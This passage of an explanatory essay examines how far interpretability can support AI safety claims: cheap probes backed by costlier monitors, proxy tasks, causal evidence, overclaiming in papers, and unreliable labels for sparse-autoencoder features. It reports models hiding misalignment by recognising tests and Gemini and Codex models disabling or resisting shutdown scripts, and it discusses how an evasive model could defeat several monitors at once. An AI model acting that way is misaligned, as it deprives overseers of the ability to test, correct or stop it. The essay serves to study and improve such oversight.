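Nanda proposes combining several methods that fail in different ways. Probes use little enough compute to run whenever a model is in use. When a probe flags something, a slower check that uses more compute can follow, such as a second model that reads the chain of thought. Interpretability can also support behavioural testing, for example by showing whether a model passed only because it detected that it was being tested.

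How much combining checks helps depends on whether they miss the same responses and how developers connect them. Suppose a probe misses 20 per cent of dangerous responses and a second check also misses 20 per cent. If both examine every response and their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of dangerous responses get past both. If they tend to miss the same responses, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent. If the second check sees only what the probe has flagged, both must catch a dangerous response to stop it. With independent misses, they stop 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and 36 per cent get through. Developers can reduce the probe's misses by setting it to flag more responses, but this also produces more false alarms. A portfolio of checks is therefore not automatically safer than the best check alone. A model that is trying to evade oversight might also learn to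 defeat several checks in the same way.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse engineering of neural networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers begin with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Because researchers can't study future models, they would choose a proxy task, which is an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. They would try the simplest methods first.

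The team's leading example is work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour because it had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), researchers addressed this by comparing the model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

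This intervention was useful even though it relied on very partial understanding, since nobody had explained how Sonnet recognised a test. It is also the best counterexample to Segerie's view that other methods would do better, and it came shortly after Potts had said that he lacked a success story. Writing more realistic tests instead is difficult when the model can detect text written by AI. However, the subtracted direction might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind's researchers don't think this happened, but they say anyone using the method has to check for it.

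Another of their cases supports Segerie. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Without access to the model's internals, the researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the finding about Gemini cannot be assumed to hold for other models.

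The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explains much of its change of direction. It spent the first half of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error allowed researchers to do. The team then tested SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this proved largely false. SAEs were good at suggesting hypotheses that researchers hadn't thought of, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

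These results are a good reason to judge tools by what people can do with them. But success on a proxy doesn't guarantee success on the real goal. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it. Google DeepMind's researchers give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, identifies this as a risk throughout.

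A reader of the team's post applied this worry to a trick for drawing secrets out of a model, in which researchers write the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. The trick sometimes works, which may be because current models aren't checking for it, and the reader expected it to work less well as models become more capable. A comparison on today's models could therefore make the trick look better than methods that use a model's internals, even though those methods will work better than the trick on later models. He suggested testing both on models that researchers have taught about the trick. Nanda agreed that such models are useful for studying one expected problem, but doubted that discoveries from exploring them freely would generalise.

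Other critics fear that understanding will be neglected. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has drawbacks that behavioural methods don't, yet must outperform them on the same measure. It predicts that the work that survives will be whatever meets that standard, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Bau (2025) replied to the team at a workshop with *In Defense of Curiosity*, which compares the field's situation to the upheaval in seventeenth-century Venetian glassmaking. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, disputes reports that the ambitious programme is dead. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two sides. It agrees with the pragmatists that the work has to be grounded in actual behaviour, but finds something missing in both approaches.

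A proxy task can test understanding, though, if researchers choose it for that purpose. They might have to find a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop it from deceiving. A researcher with a wrong explanation risks failing the second task. The team argues that full reverse engineering should be one bet among several, not that it is impossible. When asked whether they are giving up, its members reply "Maybe?" and say that they are, in a strict sense, giving up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AI safe.

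### Four points of dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how to spend research time, which people can settle without agreeing about neural networks. But the views also imply different answers to some factual questions about networks.

Safety by enumeration requires a feature's label to match what the feature does, including on unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the sentences that most strongly activated a certain neuron formed a clear pattern. On a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that a model's operations may not rest on a neat set of human concepts. Google DeepMind's researchers still use labels, but they want evidence from outside interpretability. They would trust a direction for "being tested" more if adding or removing it changed the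 model's behavior than if it only had convincing example texts.

The views also differ on how far an explanation holds beyond the prompts used to find it. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The components they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider this typical. Nanda's team thinks that networks have some clear structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules for special cases. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, come from the clear structure, though he says he can't be sure. If he is right, researchers could learn a lot about the worst dangers without explaining the messy rules, but if the dangers come from those rules, researchers could explain everything else and still miss them.

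Participants in this debate have not agreed on how much of a model researchers must understand before they can say that it contains no deception. Nanda asks whether 90 per cent would be enough, or 99, or 99.99. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and so exclude anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model that it addressed. Nanda added that a reconstruction made from labelled features might still include the hidden part, because the exact strength of each feature can carry information that its label leaves out. Unless researchers can run only the part they understand, the strength of the evidence from a search that finds no deception depends on how likely the search was to find deception if it was there.

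Finally, Olah hopes that researchers can prove things about small circuits and combine the results into claims about a whole model. A reader of Segerie's essay with experience in the theory of circuits thought this would be much harder than people appreciate. Writing out what a circuit does for every input takes a table that doubles in length with each additional yes-or-no input, so it soon becomes as impractical as checking every prompt. A proof can skip rows of the table, just as we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding up every pair, but only where the circuit has some regularity to exploit. The reader thought that training tends to produce fairly simple circuits, so researchers might succeed with some of them, but he would have been shocked if anyone could prove such things about all the circuits in a large language model.

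## How arguments slide from weaker to stronger senses

A safety argument can go wrong even when it starts from true findings about a network. Suppose a developer trains a probe that detects from a chat model's activations whether the user is a child, and concludes that the model responds more carefully to children. The probe may be highly accurate even if the model treats every user alike. The developer has assumed, without testing it, that the model uses any information a probe can detect.

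Arguments about understanding often leave out a premise in this way, and six versions recur.

| Step | Premise | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, so used | A probe can read some information from the activations | The network uses that information | Changing the information changes the behaviour as expected |
| Enough, so the only mechanism | Certain components can produce the behaviour | Nothing else produces it | No other components can produce it |
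| True on tested prompts, so true in general | An explanation holds on the prompts someone tested | It holds on all prompts | Other prompts don't differ in any way that matters to the explanation |
| Parts understood, so the whole understood | Someone knows what each part does | She knows what the network does | She also knows how the parts work together |
| Not found, so absent | A search found no dangerous cognition | There is none | The search would very probably have found it |
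| True of this version, so true of the next | A finding holds for one version of a model | It holds for the next version | Further training left the relevant mechanism as it was |

These steps aren't always mistakes. Someone may have good evidence for the missing premise but not mention it, and the conclusion may be true anyway. But readers can't judge an unstated premise, and without it the evidence supports only a weaker kind of understanding than the conclusion claims.

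### What the missing premises require

Barez and colleagues recount that between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to read many kinds of information from activations, including syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, describes a 2019 experiment in which probes reached high accuracy even on randomly assigned labels, which they could only have memorised. It also cites a 2021 finding that how easily a probe reads a property is not correlated with how important that property is to the network's task.

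Finding a circuit shows that at least one mechanism produces a behavior, but there may be others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the two-step route through Texas. Joshi and colleagues point out that the circuit a search returns can depend on incidental choices, such as the search's starting values. If a developer finds and disables a circuit behind a harmful answer, the model may still reach the same answer by another route.

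Generalising from tested prompts to all prompts is risky because a result on a test set is usually an average that depends on the mixture of prompts. Suppose removing a direction stops a model refusing 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 20 per cent in Welsh. On a test set that is 95 per cent English, the average is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20, or 86.5 per cent. If half of later requests are in Welsh, the average falls to 55 per cent. A researcher who had measured each language separately could have predicted this fall, provided the effect within each language stayed the same, but one who had tested only English could not. In causal inference, the theory of transportability sets out when an effect found in one setting should also hold in another.

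Joshi and colleagues raise a related objection to the pragmatic approach of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. A varied enough set of tests can rule out many of these even if no one has identified the actual mechanism, but a single benchmark usually can't.

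Someone can also understand every part of a system separately and still be wrong about the whole. Suppose either of two components, A and B, can produce a behaviour alone. Disabling just one changes nothing, because the other still works. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, yet disabling both stops the behaviour. How changes combine has to be tested, and the results vary. Joshi and colleagues cite one study in which separate edits to a model did not combine reliably. In another, researchers could combine task vectors, which record how training on a task changes a model's weights, by adding them together.

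Knowledge of the parts may also be at the wrong level for explaining how the whole works. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* uses the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. Physics describes every atom in it, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. In a neural network, the weights and activations correspond to the atoms, and the algorithm corresponds to the gears.

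Joshi and colleagues have an example that helps explain searches that find nothing, although they use it to make a more general point. Two iron filings look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised. Someone who only looked at them and weighed them would find no sign of magnetism in either. That result is no evidence that magnetism is absent, because neither method could have detected it, whereas a magnet would distinguish the two filings. An overseer who searches for deception likewise needs evidence that her method can detect it.

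Developers often study one model and release another. If they train a model further after studying it, its weights change, even if it keeps its name. Olah hopes that the same features recur across networks. If they do, that would partly justify applying findings about the studied model to the released one, but someone would still have to check that the particular mechanism had survived. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to write down where a finding stops applying. Their example is a result about English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small that doesn't extend to other languages, larger models or different tasks.

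An argument may take several of these steps in a row. A team might find a direction that a probe can use to detect deception, remove that direction, see no deception on its test prompts, and conclude that the next release will be honest. This assumes that the model was using the direction, that it has no other way to deceive, that the tests would have revealed deception, that later prompts resemble the tested ones, and that the next release works like this one. Even if each assumption had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

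### Pearl's three kinds of causal question

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they are trying to find out. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence that answers a question on one rung does not, by itself, answer a question on a higher one. They apply the ladder to refusal, where *y* is 1 when a model refuses and 0 when it complies, and *h* is the model's internal representation at some layer.

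Questions of association ask whether two things go together. If the chance of refusal differs according to the value of *h*, then

*p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*).

A probe that predicts refusal from *h* provides evidence of this kind. It supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not the claim that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. For example, an earlier layer might detect the name of a weapon and affect both *h* and the refusal by separate paths. The probe would then work well, but changing *h* would not affect whether the model refused. A developer who only wants to flag conversations where a refusal is likely can still use the association, as long as it lasts.

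To ask about intervention, a researcher sets *h* to a value *h̃* of her choosing, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares

*p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*))

with the normal rate of refusal. The "do" marks that she set the value herself and did not merely observe it. If the rate changes, she can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She can't yet say that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

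Adding a direction to the activations is one such intervention, and Joshi and colleagues call a direction that reliably changes behaviour a control handle. Such a direction may still mix several concepts, or it may work by a route the model doesn't normally use, much as cutting off a car's fuel stops it without the brakes.

Counterfactual questions concern a particular case. Suppose a jailbreak prompt *x*₀ has already led the model to give a harmful answer. A researcher might ask what change to *h* would have made it refuse, that is, which *h̃* would have given

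*y*_{*h*←*h̃*}(*x*₀) = 1.

The answer to a counterfactual question about one run supports a claim about that run only, and extending the claim to other prompts requires a further account of how the model works. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three stages, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher first uses the recorded run to infer the background conditions that produced that answer. She then replaces the activations at layer 5 with those from a prompt about the Colosseum. Finally, she works out what the model would have output under the same background conditions, which might be "Rome". According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation swaps carry out only the second stage.

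Joshi and colleagues conclude that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable, which seems too strong for the simplest cases. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, keeping any random choices the same and changing one set of activations the second time. If she only wants to know what the model would have output with those exact activations, the second run answers her question. Joshi and colleagues call it an open question when swapping activations gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

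A counterfactual claim is harder to test when it is about a concept rather than specific activation values. An example is the claim that a model would have complied if it had not recognised the request as harmful. To test this, a researcher has to decide which change to the activations amounts to not recognising harm, and what else should stay the same. Subtracting the refusal direction might give a different answer from swapping in activations from a harmless prompt. Many safety claims are about concepts, such as the claim that a model would have lied if it had believed nobody was watching.

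Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations. An autoencoder illustrates this, because many different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well. If *E* converts activations *h* into features and *D* converts them back, the reconstruction is *D*(*E*(*h*)). For any invertible mixing *A* of the features,

*D*(*A*(*A*⁻¹(*E*(*h*)))) = *D*(*E*(*h*)),

so a second autoencoder with thoroughly mixed features would have exactly the same reconstruction error. The preference for few active features in a sparse autoencoder rules out many of these mixtures but doesn't guarantee that only one set remains. A feature's name has a similar problem. If all the honest sentences in a researcher's examples are also formal, a feature that separates them from the dishonest ones could be about honesty or formality. She can find out by adding informal honest sentences, which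 costs far less than collecting more examples of the same kind and is much more informative.

### Wording and evidence in 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues used the ladder to study how interpretability researchers word their findings. They chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to cover the main methods, rather than sampling at random. The papers came from major conferences, a journal, workshops and preprints. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, copied out 186 empirical claims and scored them.

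Each claim received two scores from 1 to 3. The method score was 1 for observation, such as probing, 2 for intervention, and 3 for stricter tests, such as causal scrubbing or tests of whether a component is necessary. The claim score depended on wording. "Correlates with" scored 1 and "causally affects" scored 2, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" scored 3. The gap between them was

gap = max(0, claim score − method score).

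A team that trained a probe and reported that the model "encodes" sentiment would therefore have a gap of 2.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap. The gap was two rungs for 23 claims and one rung for the other 76, typically because researchers had intervened on a model and described the result as a full mechanism. About 53 per cent of claims had a gap both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate, at 64 per cent, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35 per cent.

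These figures depend heavily on the rater. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models from six companies score the same claims with the same instructions. The share of claims scored as having a gap ranged from 34.4 per cent with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 per cent with Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 was also included, and the change of procedure lowered its share by more than 11 percentage points, to 41.9 per cent. In the original session it had worked interactively with human oversight and could look up papers, whereas in the comparison it received a single fixed prompt for each claim.

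The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. They had decided in advance to count anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement. The models reached 0.66 on what a method could show, but 0.56, below the threshold, on how strong the wording was. In just under half of the cases, all seven models agreed on whether a claim had a gap.

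Agreement between language models is also weak evidence that they are right. All of them learned from text that includes interpretability papers, so they may share misreadings, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. People wrote the definitions, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers, of which 84 per cent needed no correction. But most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, so the check does not test whether human readers would have judged the wording as the models did. The researchers mention human judgements of about 25 claims, but their detailed results include no figure for agreement between people and models.

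The scoring instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist at the end of the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By the checklist's standard, the team with the sentiment probe has no gap. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gaps rested only on conventional verbs or on "the", the overall share fell to 47.0 per cent. The result is therefore less sensitive to how "encodes" is read than the inconsistency might suggest, though someone still had to judge which gaps were merely conventional.

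The study also measures only one kind of overstatement. If researchers intervene on a model and report that a component "causally affects" refusal, the study records no gap between their evidence and their claim, even if they tested twenty prompts in English and imply that the result holds for every prompt in every language.

### When loose wording is harmless

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a hurried reader, or a policymaker who saw only the abstract, might take a sentence to mean. Researchers often write "encodes" when they mean that a probe can read something, and "the circuit" may mean only the one they found. The scoring ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". That made little difference, since the notes recorded an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims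 with a gap. However, a paper that wrote "the circuit" in its abstract received no credit for allowing for other circuits in its discussion.

Strong wording can also rest on strong evidence. One paper in the sample described an algorithm learned by a network as fully reverse-engineered, which was more than the paper's main method could show. But taking that claim at face value would not have misled a reader much, because several groups had replicated the findings, the task was mathematically simple enough to leave little room for other explanations, and the account made specific predictions that could have failed.

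Experts also often speak loosely in conversation. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that neural networks are "only kind of a black box" and also called models "mysterious black boxes" that his team tries to understand. Both descriptions can be true because researchers can read every number in a network without knowing what most of them are for. Yudkowsky and Soares write that interpretability has achieved less than one-thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, but add that they didn't calculate this figure.

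One way to tell loose wording from a false inference is to check what the researchers conclude from it. Saying that a model "encodes" a user's age is harmless if they rely only on the fact that a probe can read it. But if they conclude that the model will behave differently with children, their argument depends on the stronger meaning and needs evidence for it.

### Andreessen Horowitz's claim to Parliament

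The claim that opacity had been "resolved" appeared in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which opened its inquiry in July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* argued for open-source AI on the grounds that academic researchers can't afford to build such models themselves and would otherwise have little part in developing them. The firm also warned that overbearing regulation could cause the West to lose its lead.

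The opacity of AI models was an obvious objection, because it was a reason for safety rules on open models as well as closed ones. The firm acknowledged that advocates of safety guidelines often call AI a black box, but replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". It did not say which advancements it meant.

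In 2023 researchers published early work that used sparse autoencoders to extract readable features from language models. A charitable reader could suppose that the firm was impressed by this work and said "resolved" when it meant that researchers had begun to make progress on the problem. But the firm then drew a conclusion about the integrity of whole models, which the weaker meaning can't support.

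Even completely solving the problem of opacity would not have been enough to ensure integrity. Someone who fully understood an open model might discover that it was dangerous, perhaps after thousands of people had downloaded it. To conclude that understanding would lead to integrity, the firm also had to assume that people would find any problems in time and be able to fix them.

Nanda rejected the charitable reading, writing that the statement was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Gao said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work". UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), a public summary of the inquiry published that February, still mentioned the worry that people are building machines that will exceed our understanding and control.

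Some of the people who made the claim later admitted that it was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are not neutral about the firm, report that its general partner Martin Casado had made the same claim to the US Senate at a bipartisan forum, and that he acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. The version sent to the President was also signed by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and about a dozen others. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any of the signatories has asked either government to correct the record.

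## Does a label say what a feature does?

Since Andreessen Horowitz made its claim in 2023, AI systems have labelled millions of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The usual labelling method uses only information about when a feature is active, although a label such as "harmful request" sounds like a description of what the feature does in the model.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts a list of activations *h* into feature strengths *z*, and the decoder uses these to build an approximation of *h*, called *D(z)*:

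*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*D(z)* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be inactive at any moment. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise the SAE's loss, the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total strength of the active features. Each feature has a row of *W*₁, which determines when it is active, and a column of *W*₂, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

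In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed the standard labelling procedure. They trained SAEs on activations from a middle layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They then picked 200 of each SAE's 73,728 features at random. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then took 100 other passages, 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini read the description and guessed which passages activated the feature. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Labels for one common type of SAE averaged 0.90.

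This procedure doesn't involve checking the feature's decoder direction or what the network does next. Joshi and colleagues therefore place label scores on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, association. A high score shows that the description helps distinguish passages that activate the feature from those that don't, but it doesn't show that the feature affects the network's behaviour.

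### How a high score can hide a bad label

Even as a description of when a feature is active, a label can be much less accurate than its score. Suppose a feature is active in 600 of every 100,000 passages of ordinary text: strongly in the 100 passages about volcanoes, and weakly in 500 others for no apparent reason. A researcher reads the strongest examples and labels the feature "volcanoes". If she then tests the label on 50 passages from among the strongest and 50 where the feature is inactive, it fits all of the first group and none of the second, so it scores 100 per cent. But the label is wrong for 500 of the 600 passages in which the feature is active, or 83 per cent.

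The error is so large because volcanoes are a rare subject. If 10,000 passages in every 100,000 were about volcanoes, the same 500 stray activations would make up less than 5 per cent of the total. The researcher could have found the problem by drawing her active passages at random. Only about 8 of the 50 would have been about volcanoes, and the score would have fallen to about 58 per cent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), labels for real features also scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random text and the strongest examples, though SAE features still did better than the alternatives.

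Random sampling doesn't help much when a label is too broad. Suppose another feature is active only in the 100 passages about volcanoes, but is labelled "natural disasters". That label also fits 2,000 passages about floods, earthquakes and storms, where the feature is inactive. In a balanced test, all 50 active passages fit the label, and so does about one of the 50 inactive ones, because other disasters make up only 2 per cent of the inactive text. The label therefore scores about 99 per cent. But anyone who used it to predict where the feature is active in ordinary text would pick out 2,100 passages and be wrong about 2,000 of them, or 95 per cent.

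*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked 18 scoring methods for weaknesses of this kind by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and seeing whether the score fell. Only five methods passed. One of these divides the number of passages where the feature is active and the label fits by the number where at least one of the two is true. A perfect label would score 1. "Volcanoes" scores 100/600, or 0.17, in the first example, and "natural disasters" scores 100/2,100, or 0.05, in the second. Mixing the strongest examples with random text was among the methods that failed. Balanced tests are still used. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a network designed to be easier to interpret, scores each label on ten passages where the feature is active and ten where it is inactive.

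The score of an individual feature also depends heavily on which examples are in the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly with four common methods while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels or the wording of the labels. With three of the methods, the ten best-scoring features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would produce. This variation was not visible in the averages. In one of the two models, the mean score for the most stable method stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. A developer who builds a monitor from the best-scoring features may therefore be picking them largely by luck.

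Some of the variation could be real, since a feature may respond to ordinary prose and not to computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two collections of general web text, which is hard to explain that way.

Published labels can also be plainly wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model to describe features and compared its descriptions with existing labels. Researchers examined by hand 100 cases in which an automatic judge had scored the new description zero, and blamed 43.5 per cent of them on the existing label. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its label on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, was about technical terms. The sample contained only cases of total disagreement, so the figure does not estimate how many labels are wrong overall.

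### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

One way to test whether a high score is meaningful is to run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before its first training step, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In some copies, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network, and randomised everything else. As a control, they fed trained models fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

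They trained SAEs on the activations of each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A large Llama model wrote a label for each feature, then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer networks.

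A network with random weights can't complete a sentence, so none of its features helps it do that. Labels can still fit those features, because the network preserves some of the structure in the text. The word "papers" always enters as the same list of numbers. Random arithmetic scrambles that list in much the same way each time, and an SAE can learn to recognise the result. One feature from an untrained model responded to "papers", and its label accurately mentioned academic papers and court documents. In a model with trained embeddings and otherwise random weights, the strongest examples for another feature all involved the word "small". Its label began "Adjectives describing size", and someone who read only the label might think that the network had a general concept of size.

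Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy

−Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more of them. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, and some features that responded to many different words still had labels that fitted well. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks, only that a good average label score isn't evidence that they have.

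Van der Ben and colleagues later found that Heap and colleagues' main scoring method was unreliable under every change they tried. That weakens any conclusion about individual features, but it does little to weaken this result, which compares averages and also appeared with a second method.

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues supported the result by randomising the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they kept every feature's decoder direction close to a random starting direction throughout training. Labels for this SAE's features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They conclude that current tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

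The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, however, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A direction of length 1 that turns this far has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, so training can still change it considerably. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. When the researchers fixed the encoder's directions at random, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. Random directions therefore produce some features with good labels, but far fewer than training does.

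Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, every type accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which is a problem for safety by enumeration if the dangerous features are rare.

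### Features that split, overlap and change

Labelling also assumes that each feature is a sensible unit to name. *DECODE* (2026) describes an expert who compared two features. One was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". The other was active only on "state". A label for either feature could pass its own test, and only someone who looked at both features could see the odd split between them.

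The loss function helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose the network represents "state" as the sum of a direction *s*, shared by all words beginning with "sta", and a direction *t* for that particular word, where *s* and *t* have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE could use one feature for *s* and another for *t*, each with strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Or it could use a single feature pointing along *s* + *t* with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the single feature. The "sta" feature then does not activate on "state", although the network still represents the beginning of the word. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. They call it splitting when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones.

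An overseer who relied on a feature labelled "poisons" could miss a request for ricin because of absorption. If the dictionary also had a feature for ricin, the "poisons" feature might not activate on that request, even though its label fitted nearly every other passage about poison.

Many features may also share one label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in 18 layers. In their notes, the experts recorded differences that the short labels omitted. For example, one feature was active in algebra and another in scientific writing. On average, a label narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about seven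 equally likely features.

The collection contains unusually many features about singular and plural, so the percentage would probably be lower for a random sample from a dictionary. Features in different layers may also share a label because they are stages of one process, though they could still do different things. If a report says a model uses its "plural nouns" feature to choose a verb, a reader can't tell which of the 101 features it means, or whether the others would have the same effect.

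According to research that van der Ben and colleagues cite, SAEs trained on identical data learn different features if their random starting values differ. This is a more basic problem than the poor match between Claude's smaller and larger dictionaries, which might have been due to their sizes. A feature labelled "deception" that appears in only one training run could still be a useful detector. But finding it in one run, or not finding it in another, is weak evidence of whether the model has a single internal component for deception.

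### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features were useful for detecting prompts with harmful intent. They studied a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, some disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to find synonyms for the key words in a dangerous-sounding text.

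An ordinary probe, which uses all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used only the best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, a classifier did well on the training prompts and on new ones like them, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the SAE's reconstruction did worse than one that used the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some relevant information.

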